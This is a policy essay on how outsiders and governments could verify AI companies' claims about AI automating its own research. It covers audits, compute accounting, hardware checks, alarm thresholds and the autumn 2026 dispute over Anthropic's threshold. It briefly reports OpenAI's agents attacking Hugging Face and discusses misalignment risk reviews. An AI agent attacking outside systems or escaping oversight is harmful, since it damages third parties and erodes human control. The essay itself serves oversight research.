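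Outside reviewers have caught mistakes in company reports. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Because of later evidence about the model, METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but it would probably have rejected that conclusion on the report's evidence alone. The report also relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

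### Giving the full version to a government

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full text of METR's assessment. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

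Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic says it redacted the information because rivals could use it, but a parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models. The information could still be leaked or stolen. Even specialist organisations are targets, and METR was attacked twice that spring (METR, 2026). Thieves stole a key to public models in March, and in May intruders tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near-misses. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting the committee's advisers read the full version on company premises.

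Officials with the full version could judge whether the redactions were necessary and whether METR's reasoning holds up, but they would still be reading METR's account of data that Anthropic supplied. To illustrate why this matters with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that the data are misleading and a 20% chance that a reviewer with sound data reaches the wrong conclusion.

| Independent reviewers | Calculation | Chance that all of them are wrong |
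|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% + 90% × 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 10% + 90% × 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 10% + 90% × 0.8% | 11% |

A second reviewer halves the chance of error. The chance stays above 10% no matter how many more reviewers check the figure, because they all work from the same misleading data. To get it below 10%, someone has to draw a new sample from the company's records.

The public would have to trust a government's judgment as well as METR's, unless officials published their own view of the conclusion and the redactions.

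### Comprehension audits

Auditors can question the researchers as well as check the data. Staff who direct AI agents may approve work they don't understand. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes this remark and proposes a kind of oral examination.

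An independent auditor, preferably embedded in the company, follows current work and picks an important contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to the training recipe. The people who directed the work and accepted the results are responsible for all of it, even if it includes hundreds of agent runs. After studying the contribution, the auditor questions these people without letting them use AI. No one person has to know everything, as long as somebody on the team understands each key part.

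The team must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how the work proceeded. It must also know the findings and their analysis well, but it only needs to know as much about the model's inner workings as the field as a whole does.

If the team fails, it must stop developing that contribution, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem. The team can appeal. Repeated failures suspend the responsible unit's permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases.

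Bodkin and colleagues designed these audits for safety, but they could also test automation figures. At level 3, people make the decisions and join the parts together, so if a company reports a project at that level, the people who worked on it should be able to explain the result. If they can't, the project probably belongs at level 4 or above. The audits would add little for projects reported at level 4, because a person can supervise and approve that work without understanding it.

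A small random sample would probably reveal a widespread problem. If staff fail to understand a fraction *f* of contributions, and auditors always recognise this, the chance that *n* audits find at least one case is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Twenty audits would have an 88% chance of finding a case if *f* were one in ten, but only an 18% chance if it were one in a hundred. Auditors who deliberately pick the most important work would protect better against serious mistakes, but could not use their results to estimate *f* for the whole company.

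The evidence so far is stronger for the problem than for the proposed solution. Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the volume of code had grown while human reviewers made fewer comments per line. Reviewers commented far less per line on code from automated accounts. Fewer comments could partly reflect cleaner code, and review inside a company may work differently. To support the solution, they cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more carefully and deferred less to automated systems. Researchers who expect an audit may likewise try harder to understand their work, though they may also rehearse answers written by an AI system.

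### Comparing the figures with one another

Outsiders can test some claims with arithmetic. Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers, each of whom uses an average of $2,000 of model output a day at list prices:

2,000 × $2,000 × 365 = $1.46 billion a year

Running the models costs the company less than the list price customers pay. If it costs 40–60% of that price, the researchers' agents use $580–880 million of computing a year. At $2 an hour, one H100 costs about $17,500 a year, so the agents would occupy 33,000 to 50,000 H100s. That is 2–3% of the total for a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If this company told a regulator that such agents used 0.5% of its compute, or told investors that they used 20%, either figure would need an explanation.

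This check can catch large errors but not small ones. Counting only 250 working days would lower the total to $1 billion. The choice of average matters even more. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used more than $600 a day and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Multiplying the median by 2,000 researchers gives about $440 million a year. But if usage is lognormal, as is common when a few people account for much of a total, those two figures imply a mean of about $3,800 a day and a total of nearly $2.8 billion. A company could remove this uncertainty by publishing the total.

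Comparing two figures can also show what one of them leaves out. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any moment in August, or some 22 million agent-hours that month. It also reported that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. If we assume, only for this example, that 5,000 employees each worked 160 hours that month, interactive agents would have worked 4.8 million hours. Nearly four-fifths of all agent-hours would then have come from agents not included in that ratio.

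Agreement among a company's figures is weaker evidence that they are accurate than conflict is that some are wrong, because a company can invent numbers that agree. This is harder to do when some of the numbers come from landlords, chip suppliers, electricity companies or audited accounts.

### Checking what the chips did

Regulators could compare a company's log of computing jobs with its capacity. A stock of 1.7 million chips provides 14.9 billion chip-hours a year. If the log accounted for 12 billion, the company would have to show that the remaining fifth was idle time or repairs, not unreported work. A complete log can still describe jobs falsely, so inspectors would want evidence from the machines.

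| Check | What it could add | Main limit | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and network meters | Whether chips are busy, and whether they are training one model together or handling separate requests | An agent doing research looks like an agent serving a customer | The equipment exists, but inspectors need access |
| Fingerprints of job logs | Proof that nobody changed the log later | The original entry may have been false | The cryptography is standard |
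| Repeating part of a training run | Whether the run used the declared data and method | Inspectors need access to closely guarded secrets | Researchers have demonstrated it mainly on small models |
| Signed reports from chips | Which software a chip was running | They do not show the purpose, and an owner might tamper with the hardware | Some chips can do this, but manufacturers designed it to protect customers' data |

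To fingerprint its logs, a company would run each day's log through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, and send only the string to the regulator. Changing a single entry would produce a different string. An inspector who saw the log a year later could therefore run it through the same function and compare the strings to check whether the log had been changed. Until then, the company could keep the log's contents secret.

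Inspectors would repeat part of a training run using the copies of the model that a company saves during training. They would choose two successive copies at random, carry out the declared training steps from the earlier one, and compare the result with the later one. The match need not be exact, because large numbers of chips working together can produce slightly different results each time. Yonadav Shavit, an AI researcher, proposed a scheme like this in 2023.

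These methods work better for rules about large training runs than for a warning of self-acceleration. Hardware evidence could confirm a company's total compute and roughly how much went to training. But customers' agents and the company's own research agents run on the same chips in the same way, so inspectors would still need logs and interviews to tell them apart. Meters and fingerprints would be the sensible place to start, because neither requires new chips.

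### Access for government evaluators

The AI Security Institute could do much of this checking for the UK, since its staff already test advanced models. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer from a Foreign Office minister on 3 December, describes strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and says that the institute tests the world's most capable models before deployment.

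That access is voluntary. In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether companies' "current voluntary commitments" were still enough after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee planned to question the companies, and its possible questions included whether the law should require safety tests before release (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

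The Foreign Office was answering an MP's question about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model. A duty tied to release would not cover a model that stayed paused. The institute's tests also measure what a model can do, while checking a figure such as AI's share of research requires access to company records.

In the United States, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge is not legally binding. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model under the AI Act, though its power over models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU is uncertain.

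Government evaluators also need to be independent. Onwurah also objected in the letter that the chair of ARIA, a British public body that funds research, was keeping that post while taking a senior job at Anthropic. ARIA does not test models for the government, but the institute recruits from the same small pool of experts.

A company has the strongest reason to withdraw voluntary access when the findings are unwelcome, which is also when access matters most. Governments could ask companies to agree in advance to fixed inspection dates and to a published list of the records that evaluators will see. A company could still refuse an inspection, but its refusal would be public.

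## When an indicator should trigger an alarm, and who must act

Even when outsiders have a figure they can trust, somebody must decide what to do about it. Two officials may agree that there is a 20% chance that AI is speeding up its own development but disagree about whether that is enough to act on. Much of that disagreement will come from how harmful they think a false alarm or a missed warning would be.

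### A rule for raising the alarm

Let *p* be the probability that self-acceleration is under way, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Officials who raise the alarm pay *F* if nothing is happening, so their expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Officials who stay silent pay *M* if the acceleration is real, so their expected cost is *p* × *M*. Raising the alarm is cheaper when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

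*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If missing an acceleration does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the alarm should trigger when the probability of acceleration reaches 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Officials who wait until an acceleration seems probable will therefore act too late.

*M* should include only the harm that an alarm would avert. If the government could prevent just a third of the harm, *M* would fall from 9 to 3 and the threshold would rise to 25%. Because a late alarm averts less harm than an early one, the threshold rises as time runs out, even though the danger has grown.

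*F* should include lost trust. Israel's false alarm of May 1973 made the next warning easier to dismiss. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a real alarm will come later, and a false alarm now lowers the chance that leaders respond to it from 80% to 60%. That adds 20% × 30%, or 6%, of *M* to *F* and raises the threshold from 10% to about 15%.

### Small steps for weak evidence

Each possible response needs its own threshold because the harm from a mistake differs by response. A single alarm would force officials to choose between doing nothing and doing everything. The ratios in this table are invented, with the harm from a false alarm set at 1 for each response.

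| Response | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the company for specific records | 99 | 1% | A senior official |
| Send in outside evaluators | 19 | 5% | The head of an agency |
| Make the company wait before a new model joins its research | 4 | 20% | A regulator or minister |
| Stop the largest training runs | 1 | 50% | A head of government, preferably with allies |

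In the earlier example of a company whose benchmark scores began to rise faster, the observers' estimate rose from 10% to 14% and then to 45%. Officials using this table would have asked for records and sent evaluators at the start. They would have imposed a wait at 45% but would not have stopped any training.

The less demanding steps also produce evidence for deciding whether to take the more demanding ones. A request for records can provide more evidence after an alarm, as extra flights did after each alert about a Soviet nuclear test, provided the company has to answer it.

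Officials also need a rule for ending each step. If they imposed a wait when the estimate reached 20% and lifted it whenever the estimate slipped to 19%, no company could plan around it. They could avoid this by lifting the wait only when the estimate fell below, say, 10%.

### The thresholds that exist

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is close to this.

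The other concerns pace, and requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as in two years at the baseline. Anthropic compares the pace with both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

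The words "plausibly" and "expect" make the threshold suitable for a warning. "Plausibly" sets a low standard of proof for the cause, which is the hardest part to establish. "Expect" lets the company act on forecasts before slower measures, such as benchmark trends, confirm them. But outsiders will find it hard to check a threshold worded this way, because they can see neither the forecasts nor most of the evidence about causes.

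OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. The lower one, "High", is the mid-career engineer test described earlier. A model reaches the upper one, "Critical", if it is a superhuman research scientist. It also reaches "Critical" if it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and the company keeps up that pace for several months. By the time OpenAI had confirmed three months at that pace, it would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate.

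Researchers at Forethought have proposed a threshold that is met when software progress alone reaches three times its earlier pace. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), Joshua Clymer and colleagues call for basic safeguards once AI agents either significantly automate AI development or significantly accelerate it.

| Threshold | What triggers it | What outsiders could check |
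|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pace | Two years of progress in one, with AI plausibly a substantial cause | The pace, roughly and late, from released models |
| Anthropic, replacement | A model that could replace all its researchers | Part of it, by testing released models |
| OpenAI, High | Help worth a mid-career engineer for each researcher | Very little without a trial inside the company |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman researcher, or new generations in a fifth of the time | The pace, if the company releases the models |
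| Forethought | Software progress three times as fast | The pace, if the company also publishes its training compute |
| Clymer and colleagues | Significant automation or significant acceleration | Some of the acceleration, but automation only from company records |

Anthropic's alarm threshold, a doubling of the overall pace of progress, may be almost the same as Forethought's, a tripling of the pace at which methods improve. Under Cotra's formula, the two are equal if methods normally supply half of progress. If methods supply more than half, Anthropic's threshold would be reached first. OpenAI's "Critical" level is much higher. It requires a fivefold overall pace, which means methods would have to improve nine times as fast if they supply half of progress.

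Outsiders could not verify from public data whether any of these thresholds had been crossed, since each depends on either the cause of the acceleration or work that stays inside the company. Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists its threshold for automated research among the parts of the policy that had changed since the previous report.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

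Investors were the first to hear that Anthropic was close to its threshold. In its original filing for a share sale, on 26 October, the company warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact. A week later, it added that this had already happened. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes another addition, that internal estimates and expectations for future models suggested Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

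Five judgments followed one another in nine days:

| Date | Who judged | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Anthropic, to investors | It may imminently meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR, on models from 15 July | They had plausibly crossed it already |
| 6 November | Cotra, on progress up to October | Anthropic seems to have crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
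| 10 November | Anthropic, to investors | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and overall progress |

These statements conflict less than they seem to. METR reviewed the August risk report, which covered models from July. Cotra relied on METR's separate assessment, which ran to the end of October. Anthropic's 9 November statement was about one model, and its statement the next day was about the direction of its research.

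METR called the doubling an early-warning threshold and agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. These findings are compatible because a company should cross an early-warning threshold before its models become dangerous. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but did not remove anything from it. If limited ability is the main protection, doubling the pace of progress halves the time that protection lasts.

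According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a researcher who thought there was a 30% chance that the models had crossed it would also lean that way. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should trigger at 10% under the alarm rule. METR and Anthropic could have made these views more useful by publishing each researcher's probability.

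The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. If Anthropic's scores now rise by 29 points a year, the pace has nearly doubled from a baseline of 15 points a year. It is only 1.6 times as fast if the baseline is 18, a rate that human-driven progress may have reached in some earlier period. Outsiders can't determine which baseline is right, but the company could publish the one it uses.

### What Anthropic did after crossing its threshold

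Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. According to the filing of 10 November, the company was "evaluating the implications" and further reports would follow. The filing did not name the future models behind the forecast, or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them and when.

The policy contains a plan for this point. Anthropic intends to record critical development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended, and tougher internal tests of its safeguards against misuse. None of these steps slows the research by itself. The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to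 following them unilaterally".

Commercial pressure limits what a company's own alarm can achieve. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would bear the cost while its rivals continued. By the time of the November filing, it had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so leaving much of that capacity idle would be very expensive.

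### Who should decide

A company and the public lose different amounts from false alarms and misses. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a miss causes a loss of 9, and the company bears all of the first but only a tenth of the second. The company then loses 0.9 from a miss, so its threshold for raising an alarm is 1 ÷ 1.9, or 53%, while the public's is still 10%. At any probability between the two, the company could honestly conclude that an alarm was not worth raising, even though the public would be better off if it raised one.

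Evaluators are better placed to estimate the probability, since they do not lose sales if they raise an alarm. METR has shown that a small outside team can do this when a company cooperates. But METR cannot order anybody to act, and it has no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. That decision is political, as is the choice of values for *F* and *M*.

A sensible division of responsibility would have evaluators estimate the probability of rapid AI self-acceleration and publish it as a number, while elected governments decide in advance which probability triggers which response. The company would supply the data and could object to the estimate in public, but would not have the final word. Officials could take the less disruptive steps themselves and leave ministers to decide whether to halt training.

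The arrangement needs a government that can see the evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR assessment and whatever else the company knows. Most other governments can't subpoena a company in California, and the British government tried a different approach.

### The letter to the British Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the two directors of the UK's AI Security Institute, sent a warning to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, which the institute published the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They added that no reliable evidence suggests current techniques can keep more capable systems safe as companies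 automate more of their development work.

The letter supported this with figures from companies. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity. Anthropic's AI led 26% of its research work in August, but that figure was about three months old when it reached Burnham. If the percentage had kept following the bell-curve pattern described earlier, it would have been nearly 60% by then. The government's specialists were citing a number that Anthropic had already made public and that may have been badly out of date.

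Burnham responded quickly. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He had asked the institute to publish its letter and had already spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their own research (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to be transparent and work with the institute.

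Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

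The letter worked better as a warning than the one a US committee gave in November 1950, when nobody halted the troops advancing in Korea. The head of government received the letter, acted within a day and let the public read it. The first steps also required few resources, so even a modest probability of self-acceleration would justify them.

They do not yet give Britain any new evidence, though. Burnham asked companies to be open but did not require it, and Anthropic refused a parliamentary committee's request for the full METR assessment four days later. The second and third guardrails could lead to regular reporting, but none of the four specifies a level of acceleration at which governments must act. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) gives 2027 as the target for a deal. If the G20 reached one in June, seven months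 after the letter, a company improving its models at twice the old pace would by then have made progress that used to take 14 months.

### A time budget

Delays like this add up between a company's first use of a model and a government's decision. The middle columns of this table assume that outsiders rely on public releases, and the last two assume that a government has prepared. Progress is measured in months at the old pace, for a company whose pace has doubled.

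| Step | Months, public evidence | Progress made | Months, with preparation | Progress made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the release | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Seeing a trend | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Verifying it | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Deciding what to do | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 4.5 | 9 |

A ten-month delay therefore means 20 months of progress. A government could save the first three months by requiring companies to report test scores when they first use a model. It could shorten verification by keeping evaluators inside the company all year, and shorten the decision by agreeing on its responses in advance. Seeing a trend is harder to speed up because it takes several new models.

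Some of the figures in the middle columns are optimistic. Public scores may well not show a doubling within six months, let alone three. If that step took six months, the total would be 13 months, or 26 months of progress. METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment and published it a week later, so two months for verification would be quick by 2026 standards.

The budget also assumes that the pace of progress doubles once and then stays level. If it started at twice the old rate and then doubled every six months, ten months would bring about as much progress as 38 months at the old rate, and governments would be making their decision from measurements that were out of date by that much.

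The real case took longer than ten months. METR dates the faster pace at Anthropic from October 2025, and Burnham's response came almost 14 months later. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part at first, so not all of this time was a delay in detecting self-acceleration. There may have been little self-acceleration to detect until well into 2026.

Whether ten months is too slow depends on how much lead time remains. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from a few of Anthropic's automation figures that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If this simple projection is right, a government that began the ten-month process in December 2026 would decide in October 2027, perhaps two or three months before Claude was doing nearly all of the research.

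Verifying a trend and deciding what to do take four months in the budget's middle columns, so officials who started from nothing would not finish within the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed. With preparation, both steps take six weeks and would fit within it.

### Whether an alarm would speed up rivals

A public alarm, like publishing company figures, might make matters worse by intensifying the race between companies and between countries. Similarly, in the late 1950s, public fear that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles helped speed up the American missile programme, although satellite pictures later indicated that the Soviet Union had very few of them.

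The alarm rule can take account of this. Let *R* be the harm that an announcement does by speeding up rivals, whether or not the alarm is correct. An alarm is then worthwhile when

*p* > (*F* + *R*) ÷ (*F* + *M*)

With *F* at 1 and *M* at 9, an *R* of 1 raises the threshold from 10% to 20%, and an *R* of 3 raises it to 40%. The objection is therefore a reason to demand stronger evidence before a public alarm. It would be a reason for permanent silence only if the race set off by a warning did as much harm as unchecked acceleration (*R* as large as *M*).

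An alarm can speed up rivals by revealing how a company went faster, or merely that it did. Companies can fairly keep their methods secret to avoid helping rivals in the first way, and Anthropic's redactions do this. But Anthropic let METR publish its headline finding, so the company evidently thought that rivals would gain little from the finding alone. OpenAI had already published figures on its own automation in September, and its leaders would have known without METR's finding that AI could help with research.

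Foreign governments may know less than rival companies do, so an announcement could influence them more. But Burnham used the British warning to call for an international agreement, and it is hard to negotiate limits on something the other parties have not heard about.

A confidential warning has a much smaller *R*, so a government could act on one at 10% and wait for 20% before going public. In the time budget, officials could then begin verifying a trend while the evidence was still too weak for an announcement. They could not rely on secrecy for long, because staff talk to journalists and a sudden inspection would suggest that something had changed. The government would therefore need its public explanation ready from the first day.
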